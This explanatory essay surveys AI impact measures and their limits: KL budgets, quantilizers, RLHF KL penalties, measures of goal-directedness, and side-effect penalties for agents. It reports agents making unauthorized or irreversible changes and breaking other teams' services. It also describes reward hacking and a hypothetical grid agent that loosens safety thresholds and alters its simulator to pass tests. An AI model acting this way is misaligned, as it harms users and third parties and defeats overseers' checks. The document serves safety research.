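The floor applies to disasters as well as tasks. Neither Bostock nor Gerchinovitz and colleagues apply it to disasters, so the figures here are new arithmetic based on their inequality. Suppose a system's total impact is limited to 1 bit, and a disaster has a default probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. If the system raises that probability to p, the floor in bits is very nearly 30p minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, because 2⁻³⁰ is so small. At p = 4.2% this is about 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, so the system cannot raise the disaster's probability above about 4%.

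A simpler formula from Gerchinovitz and colleagues gives a rougher limit without any trial and error. The probability can be at most (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p₀), which here is 2/30, or 6.7%. Solving the exact floor for other cases gives these limits:

| Probability by default | Limit with 0.1 bit | Limit with 1 bit | Limit with 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 4 | 42% | 81% | 100% |
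| 1 in 1,024 | 3% | 16% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion (2⁻³⁰) | 0.5% | 4% | 36% |

These are worst cases, in which the system uses its whole budget to make the disaster more likely. Even so, 4% is far too high for a disaster that would otherwise almost never happen. Keeping its probability below one in a million would require a budget under about 0.000009 bits. With that budget, a system could raise its chance of success on a task from 50% to less than 50.2%. A budget strict enough to rule out catastrophe on this argument alone would therefore allow almost no useful work.

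The budget also has to cover everything the system ever does. Suppose one coin is flipped each day for thirty days, and a disaster happens only if they all land heads. A system that makes each coin land heads has an impact of 1 bit a day, and by the end of the thirty days the disaster is certain.

The direction of the divergence matters too. Unlike KL(q ‖ p), KL(p ‖ q) averages over what would have happened by default, so outcomes that are very unlikely by default barely count. With a budget of 1 bit in this direction, a system could raise the probability of any disaster to about 50%, no matter how unlikely it had been. Swapping the two distributions by mistake would therefore remove nearly all the protection.

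### Where the floor is zero or beside the point

The floor approaches zero when the target was already likely. An AI with a backup that succeeds 99% of the time raises the chance of success only from 0.99 to 0.9999, which requires less than 0.01 nats.

At the other extreme, the floor is infinite for any event that the default rules out completely, so no finite budget would let a system cause one, even if it were good. A cure that people had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding is subject to the same 4% limit as a plague with those odds. The formula depends only on probabilities, not on how much anyone wants the outcome, so a designer who wants to permit the cure must specify that separately.

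The limit also depends on whose probabilities are used. If one expert puts the default chance of a disaster at one in a billion and another at one in a thousand, a budget of 1 bit limits the chance of disaster to 4% by the first estimate and 16% by the second. The inequality guarantees only that the scores are consistent with the forecast, so with the outdated weather model that missed the aimed hurricane, the floor is zero.

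In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C finds it odd that entropy in physics has a similar dependence on the observer. Entropy is meant to capture how much work a system can do, and a machine's capacity for work should not change because an outside observer's beliefs change. The post favours algorithmic entropy, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that could produce a description of the system's state. This length depends on the state itself, apart from a small dependence on the programming language. But no general procedure can calculate it, so a designer could not simply replace the forecast with it.

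## Limiting the search instead of its effects

Impact measures compare what the system does with what would happen otherwise. Designers could avoid that comparison by limiting how hard the system searches for a plan, regardless of the plan's effects. The best-known proposal of this kind is the quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it.

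A quantilizer needs a trusted source of actions, such as a model of what human experts would do in its situation. It ranks the source's actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q (the top 1% if q is 0.01), and picks one of those at random, favouring actions that the source takes more often. It imitates the source when q is 1 and picks the best action the source could ever take when q is close to 0.

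### A limit on harm that needs no forecast

The quantilizer keeps a slice of the source's probability of size q and scales it up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the source. Expected harm is the harm of each action times its probability, added up over all actions, so it grows by the same factor at most:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the source

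Suppose one in a million of the source's actions causes a disaster, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. The disaster rate is then 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. This bound requires knowing that the source rarely takes disastrous actions, but not which actions those are. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more of the goal. If a system made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the source does, the guarantee would fail if all the harm came from that action.

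A quantilizer handles harmless disturbances better than an impact penalty does. Cooling a data centre in the ordinary way changes next year's weather, but experts do it all the time, so the quantilizer can do it freely. If experts would try to aim a hurricane at a port once in a billion choices, the quantilizer would do so at most once in ten million. This limit holds even if nobody can forecast the storm. It also holds if a backup would have done the same thing, because it applies to the system's own choice.

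The limit is much weaker when ordinary actions can steer the outcome. Suppose the source picks among thousands of ordinary fan schedules, and 1% of them send the hurricane into the port. If a quantilizer with q at 0.01 can predict which ones, and its flawed goal favours a hit, it can make the hit certain. The guarantee allows this because it caps harm at 100 times the source's rate, and 100 times 1% is 100%.

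MIRI also considers whether a quantilizer would build a more dangerous machine. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might reach it by building a powerful optimizer. A quantilizer would do this at most 1/q times as often as the source, so there is some protection if the source almost never builds such machines.

### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The guarantee covers harm but not the loss of benefits that the goal leaves out. Suppose one in a thousand of the source's actions does a million points of good, another one in a thousand does as much harm, and the goal leaves out both effects. The source breaks even on average. If the harmful actions rank in the top 1% and the good ones don't, a tenth of the quantilizer's actions are harmful, and it loses 100,000 points per action on average.

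Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if there is a limit to how much good the goal can leave out. If there is a limit to the harm it can leave out but not to the good, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. Carey's post *when to use quantilization* puts fully general, autonomous tasks in this last group, because even ordinary actions can have enormous consequences through butterfly effects.

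Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. In the example of the twenty close elections, suppose the source picks each voter's breakfast by tossing a coin, and the system quantilizes each breakfast separately with q at 0.5. The system can then choose the breakfast that elects its candidate every time. Each choice at most doubles the probability of any harm, but together they make one particular combination of winners 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The limit is still a factor of two if the harms from the separate elections add up, but it rises to about a million if the harm comes from one party winning all twenty. With q at 0.01, three choices are enough to reach a factor of a million.

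The designer can restore the factor of two by having the system rank complete sets of twenty breakfasts and pick from the best half. The system then wins about 12 elections on average instead of 20. The designer must know in advance which choices belong together, just as they must when measuring the impact of a group of AIs.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Systems that maximized those rewards exploited the flaws. A car stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish line, a hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations and performed better than the maximizers on all three tasks by the true standard. They clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot but did somewhat worse than it on the other two tasks.

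The guarantee held only for pinball, so the results do not follow the theory closely. Carey's quantilizers were also approximations trained on limited data. A commenter in a Forethought discussion about risk-averse AIs called training quantilizers an open problem.

### Keeping a model close to its base

Developers of language models use a related limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then trains to score well on it. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, developers penalize it for moving away from the base model it started as:

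objective = average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ base model)

This has the same form as an impact penalty, with β in place of λ, but the KL divergence compares what the two models write or do, so even harmless rewording adds to the penalty. If the base model would answer a question yes or no with equal probability, always answering yes gives a divergence of 1 bit, whether the question is about a meal or a missile launch.

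Comparing behaviour is practical because developers can calculate the penalty from the two models' probabilities, without predicting anything about the world. The model also cannot lower its penalty by cancelling the effects of its work, and a backup doesn't hide its steering. But the penalty is zero for anything the base model would have done, including harmful steering.

The penalty also indirectly limits effects in the world. If the world responds to both models' outputs in the same way, the KL divergence between the outcomes cannot exceed the KL divergence between the outputs. The earlier limits on disasters therefore apply, with the base model's disaster rate as the default. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting errors in its reward. A small limit on KL divergence keeps hacking rare if the base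 model rarely hacks.

A quantilizer is stricter than a limit on KL divergence that allows the same total divergence, because it caps how much more likely each action can become, while the KL limit caps only an average across actions. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer diverges from its source by log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000. A system limited only to 6.6 bits of KL divergence could raise it to about 38%.

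*GARDO* (2025), which studies image-generating models, gives the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the base model produces a disastrous output one time in a million, and the flawed reward scores it 20 points above everything else. With β at 1, the output's odds grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the trained model produces it 99.8% of the time. With β at 2, it does so about 2% of the time. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model, only the flawed reward determines which one the trained model favors.

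As with λ, a stronger penalty lowers performance. In experiments with image models, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but did not perform as well as the paper's own method without one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a model held close to a mediocre base model will not perform well unless the reward is good, but that loosening the penalty lets it exploit the reward's errors again.

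### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL penalty by producing outputs with enormous scores a tiny fraction of the time.

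Suppose the base model scores above a threshold t with probability 1/t³, and training raises that probability to 10/t. This adds about 15 points to the average reward, whatever the value of t.

| Threshold t | Probability under the base model | Probability after training | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
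| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

In the last row, the model behaves like its base in all but one case in 100,000. If the extreme scores come from errors, people therefore gain almost nothing from the higher reward. The limit on how likely a disaster can become still holds, but nothing limits how bad the rare output could be.

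The outcome is better when the reward's errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. Kwa and colleagues proved that if such errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. They tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. A language model that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

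Light tails are not enough if errors tend to accompany low true value, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that they often do in practice. They also could not rule out that a better search would find more extreme scores. But a heavy tail does not mean that training will find a low-penalty exploit, since the proof shows only that one exists. Capping the reward would remove the problem, but a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to reduce the size of a very large loss.

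*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs whose probability rises by a large factor. Higher orders of the divergence give these outputs more weight. At order 1 it equals KL divergence, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest factor, the quantity a quantilizer limits. In the table, the divergence of order 2 rises as the exploit becomes more extreme, while KL divergence falls almost to zero.

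Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of suitable order also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, the flawed reward matched a more reliable one more closely under higher orders than under a KL penalty, including when they attacked the reward model with specially chosen text. A Rényi penalty is therefore closer to a quantilizer than a KL penalty is, but it still depends on a safe base model.

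### A base model that has to guess

The base model is usually an imitation of people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that staying close to the base model does not guarantee staying close to the people, because the base model may allow actions they would never take. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. A trained model that copies the base model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the base model and an infinite one from the people.

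Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. For any explanation of how people behave, a second one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Both fit the data so far equally well. If the second takes 200 more bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the first's weight. A trained model can therefore switch to pursuing reward when the event occurs, for a total penalty of about 200 bits, however long it then continues.

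More training data helps very little, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex only extremely slowly as data is added. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student, played by another language model, Mixtral. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was also the base model, and the teacher could depart from it by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation.

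With 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. Each silence led the student to stay silent too, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used much of its allowance at the start. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less successfully. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

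A limit of 10 nats would let a model always do something that would otherwise occur in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student like this, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from real people than from Mixtral. Empty replies were no less frequent in longer conversations, although the same total limit was spread over more words. The experiment supports the idea that an imitator assigns too much probability to simple, strange behaviour, but it did not involve a catastrophe or a highly capable planner.

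Cohen and colleagues propose instead that the system keep several plausible models of the trusted people and give each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 1% and 0, the system gives it 0 and never takes it. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, this limits the system at least as strictly as comparing it with the people themselves would. Cohen and colleagues summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They acknowledge that such a limit could hold back a system that is better than people, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

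### Looking for the aim itself

In a discussion of his test cases, Filan was most excited about more direct checks, using tools that look inside a system and detect when it is deliberately optimizing a part of the world that its designers don't want it to care about. Such tools would flag a system that aimed a hurricane at a city, but not one that moved a hurricane by accident. He thought this might require several philosophical advances, including better accounts of what optimization is and how something inside a mind refers to something outside it.

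MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a formal measure that needs only a system's behaviour. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the system's choices: that it is pursuing a certain goal, with some level of skill, and that it is choosing at random. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The score is

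0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19 nats

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that finds it 80% of the time scores 0.19, which is also the smallest KL divergence that raises success from 50% to 80%.

This measure gives random knocks a score of zero however much they change, so it handles harmless disturbance well. Whether it detects hidden steering depends on the kind of backup. If the backup takes over only when the controller is missing, the controller's choices still affect the outcome, so it scores high where an impact penalty gives zero. If the backup also corrects bad choices, as Shin would in the Go game, the controller cannot change the final result, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. An observer could still detect the steering by measuring something earlier,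 such as the board position before Shin steps in.

The observer therefore has to measure the right things, because a system that steers something nobody measures may get a misleadingly low score. Any system that acts predictably also looks fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so an observer who measures only a language model's text learns little about the model. The calculation requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small gridworld.

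Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see deeper problems both in this definition and in attempts to find goals inside a model. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A safety check that depended on the observer's choices, as forecasts do, might still be useful, but two observers could disagree about whether a system had passed.

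Behaviour can also mislead, because a system may fail from lack of skill or behave well during a test to serve some other aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a grid. When they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

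The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from inside the model, including the model's position and the goal, and some of its planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. This is an early step towards what Filan wanted, but Arghal and colleagues had set the goal and could label every square, so they knew what to look for. Finding a goal that nobody suspects, without such labels, is much harder.

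Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting a model's agency without identifying its goal. They would train probes to measure three traits: how rigidly the model keeps its preferences, how much it does without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. "Agency sliders" would then adjust the model's internal activity to hold each trait at a chosen level. Regulators could set lower limits for riskier uses, or a ceiling for all systems.

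If the sliders worked, switching on a fan would not count against a system, and a backup would not hide its persistence. Boddy and Joseph have not tested the sliders. The limits would also apply to persistence in pursuing good goals, which a system that runs a data centre needs. Boddy and Joseph suggest keeping persistence high in critical infrastructure for reliability. Lowering persistence might stop a system from steering a storm with daily corrections, but a plan that needed only one intervention would require very little persistence.

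## Side-effect penalties in language-model agents

Companies now use language models as agents that edit code, send email and run commands with little supervision. These agents already cause side effects in ordinary work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model changed something it had no permission to change. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket about the same outage. More than half of the violations came from ambiguous requests. If two emails had the same subject, a model often forwarded one instead of asking which the user meant, despite instructions to ask. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, which a developer who checked only for success would miss.

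This measure compares the agent's changes with a list of permitted ones, which somebody has to write for each task. It counts an unauthorized change whether or not it harms anyone, and it does not require predicting what would have happened without the agent.

Some side effects are plainly harmful. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects 150 cases of unintended harm by coding agents, about half of which involved deleting or wiping data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions that agents from several companies took on production systems.

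### Favours at an absent team's expense

*The Helpful Agent Problem* tests whether a penalty can reduce such harm. Two agents work in a shared code repository, each on its own task, and each earns 10 points for every hidden test its work passes. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that belongs to the other, the owner. The requester cannot edit the file and is instructed to send the change to a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops answering. The owner can edit the file but earns nothing by helping and has not been told to help. It often makes the change anyway, which the researchers call a favour.

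Three other teams have services in the repository but take no part in the conversation. In what the researchers call trap tasks, the obvious change breaks one of these services, while a more careful change does the job safely. In one task, for example, the requester needed to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limited everyone to 100. Raising the shared limit altered every team's service, whereas adding a separate limit for the requester's service left the others unchanged.

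The researchers tested one model each from OpenAI (GPT-6-Luna), Google (Gemini-3.7-Flash), Anthropic (Claude-Sonnet-5.5) and DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Overall, 43.7% of favours on trap tasks broke an absent team's service. The rates for three of the models ranged from 25% to 75%, but Claude-Sonnet-5.5 caused harm in at most 1.4% of its favours, so a model can be careful without an explicit penalty.

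The researchers tried the penalty only on GPT-6-Luna, in 20 runs of ten trap tasks each. They applied it through the prompt, without retraining the model. They told both agents that each would lose 10 points whenever an absent team's test failed, and before each task they showed them a record of the points lost so far. In two other conditions, the agents lost no points but received an automatic report on the previous task. The basic report listed the failed tests, who had changed which shared files, and which files would fix the failures if restored. The causal report also identified the exact line or setting responsible.

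| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that were harmful | Harmful favours in 200 tasks | Harmless favours in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Basic report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but it also reduced the number of favours overall, so requesters completed fewer tasks. The researchers conclude that the penalty made cooperation safer partly by reducing it. The counts suggest that this reduction accounts for only a small part of the effect. GPT-6-Luna did 141 favours under the penalty, and 34 of them were harmful. At the earlier rate of harm, about 62 would have been.

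The transcripts contain examples of both responses. In the task with the shared limit, the owner raised the limit for everyone when there was no penalty, but added a separate limit when there was a penalty. In another task, the owner made a safe change when there was no penalty. Under the penalty, the owner said only that it had no objection, and the change never happened.

Every trap task had a safe solution that earned full points, so an agent that maximized its score would have done no harm. The agents could not see the absent teams' tests, and the tests they could run still passed after a harmful change. The remaining harm therefore probably came from consequences the agents failed to notice.

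The reports worked about as well as the penalty, and the agents did more favours than before. With only 20 runs in each condition, the differences between 34, 42 and 36 harmful favours are too small to rank the methods. The penalty also came with information about failed tests, so the experiment does not show how much of the penalty's effect came from the loss of points.

This penalty applied to identified harm to a known party, not to impact in general. The owner could have rewritten all its files without losing a point, as long as the absent teams' tests still passed. The choice of baseline hardly mattered, because the repository started each task in the same clean state and nobody else was changing it. The researchers avoided most of the problems of measuring impact by working out beforehand what each absent team needed and writing tests for it.

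In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents to make only the changes their own tasks required. This stopped all favours. Owners still finished their work, but no requester completed a task. A penalty with a very high λ would have much the same result.

### Training agents to avoid bad actions

A penalty in a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, instead applied penalties during reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail, and one of them also deletes a directory. If only success counts, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing. With a 1-point penalty for the deletion, the average is −0.25, so training discourages the attempt that deleted the directory and slightly encourages the other three. (The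 actual method applies the penalty to the offending action, not to the whole attempt.)

On a set of command-line tasks, the penalty reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's forbidden actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The model also took about three times as many productive actions as a model trained only on success, so the penalty did not make it passive. But both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so this test provides little evidence about capable agents. In easier simulated tasks, models with up to 8 billion parameters had high success rates and almost no violations.

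Li and Shi penalize an agent for breaking fixed rules, such as one against deleting a database. When they removed the reward for success and kept the penalty, the success rate fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. To prevent this, they kept the reward for success and added a small reward for complying with a rule, such as checking a condition before acting. They warn against using another AI model to judge compliance, because the agent may learn to fool it.

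Rules like these have to cover every tool an agent might use. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools into four kinds: those that only calculate, those that only read information, those that make a change someone can correct later, and those that do something irreversible. The label depends on consequences for people rather than the size of the change. Sending an email, for example, adds only one message to a mailbox, but it is irreversible because people will read it. The agent must propose any irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm before taking it.

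Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples of correct behaviour. One model with 4 billion parameters took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks before training, and none afterwards. But in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, the number rose from 7 in 547 tasks to 24 or 37 after training, depending on the training data. The model often paid for items without asking.

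The cause seems to be that the model saw the tools' names and descriptions in training but not the labels, so it learned to be careful with certain office tools rather than with irreversible actions in general. When Kovalenko and Redchych added the labels to the descriptions and varied the tools' names, the number in the shop fell only from 24 to 19.

They also tried training models against examples of mistakes. The most cautious version took 5 unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop, compared with 24 for a version given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. But it completed 67% of the shop tasks instead of 84%, a trade-off similar to that of raising λ.

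### Counting harm instead of change

The favours experiment defined harm through tests that somebody had written in advance. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer a general definition. An action harms a person if it leaves that person worse off than some default action would have done:

harm = the expected value of max(U(default) − U(action), 0)

U measures how well off the person is, and the comparison assumes the same luck in both cases. The agent maximizes U − λ · harm. The maximum with zero keeps harm from being negative, so benefits do not reduce the penalty.

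Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Among 100 typical patients, the results are as follows:

| | Survivors | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Patients whose fate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
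| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

An agent that optimizes only for survival is indifferent between the treatments. A penalty on all change favours treatment 1 but still penalizes the 30 lives it saves. A penalty on harm applies only to the 10 deaths that treatment 2 causes.

Penalizing only harm would also remove the incentive to offset a cancer cure. In the earlier example, the cure earned 10 points, λ was 5, and a change of 100 deaths counted as one unit of impact. With this penalty, the cure alone scores 10 because it harms nobody. If the AI also kills 100 other people, its score falls to 5.

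The comparison with a default also matters when outcomes are risky whatever the agent does. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, an AI manages an investment for Alice with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An agent that penalizes variation never makes the trade, and may cancel the investment to avoid market risk. An agent that penalizes harm ignores losses Alice would have suffered anyway, so it never reduces her expected return. With λ above about 12, it makes the trade instead of multiplying her investment.

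Richens and colleagues prove that under fairly weak conditions, any objective that depends only on what actually happens can lead to needless harm after the environment changes, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. But their alternative requires a causal model of what would have happened otherwise and knowledge of what makes people better off, so it is not an impact measure independent of human values.

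It also brings back the problem of chaos. Suppose cooling a data centre moves next year's hurricane from one town to another. If we hold chance fixed and compare this with the system doing nothing, people in the second town are worse off, and the first town's gain does not cancel the harm. Comparing forecasts would solve this problem, but it would make the two treatments look identical, because both lower a patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%.

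A backup can hide harm just as it hides impact. For cases that the simple comparison gets wrong, Richens and colleagues provide a more complex measure that follows the path from action to outcome.

#### Penalizing the rate of harm

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalize how often an action leaves people worse off than a reference action would:

utility = outcome − β × (probability that the outcome is worse than under the reference action)

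In their example, four patients each need treatment twice, with surgery or medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication for the second treatment lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 0.5 to 0.25. For that second treatment, surgery adds an average of 0.25 points per patient over medication and has a harm rate of 0.5, so medication is the better choice for any β above 0.5.

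They tested the method on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. Without a penalty, the system achieved an average outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 26.8%. With β between 3 and 7, the harm rate fell to 6.5–13% and the outcome fell to 4.9–5.7. The treatments recorded in the data did worse on both counts, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

Nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments at once, so these harm rates are estimates, and Li and colleagues have to assume how closely a patient's results under the two would be related. The penalty worked under all three assumptions they tried, but they estimated harm in the evaluation with the same kind of model that set the penalty. A harm rate also counts a slight worsening the same as a death, but they define another measure that accounts for the size of the loss.

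### Neglect and deliberate search

All the language-model experiments study side effects that systems cause through neglect. GPT-6-Luna broke other teams' services because it took the obvious route and missed the consequences. None of the experiments gave a highly capable system a penalty and checked whether it would search for harmful plans with a low penalty. Li and Shi come closest, because reinforcement learning itself searches for behaviour that avoids the penalty. But their models were small, and their count of violations would not include damage from actions the rules did not cover. They call testing a highly capable model an important next step.

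One task in the favours study does resemble a loophole. The requester needed a larger share of a message queue's capacity. Without the penalty, the owner raised the requester's allocation from 2 units to 6, which left less capacity per unit. With the penalty, the owner also raised the total capacity in the configuration file from 1,200 messages per second to 1,680, which kept capacity at 120 per unit. The favour counted as harmless, although nobody had shown that the extra capacity existed outside the file. GPT-6-Luna may have made this change as a proper fix, and there is no sign that it was trying to evade the penalty, but a strong optimizer would have reason to look for changes like this.

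*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes how such a search could go wrong in a more serious setting. A superintelligent coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Random changes would probably cause only small problems, since the agent needs some skill to get its code accepted. But a capable agent could see that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. It could then loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that the code still passes. An impact penalty that counted only failed tests, as in the favours study, would remain at zero while the grid became more dangerous.
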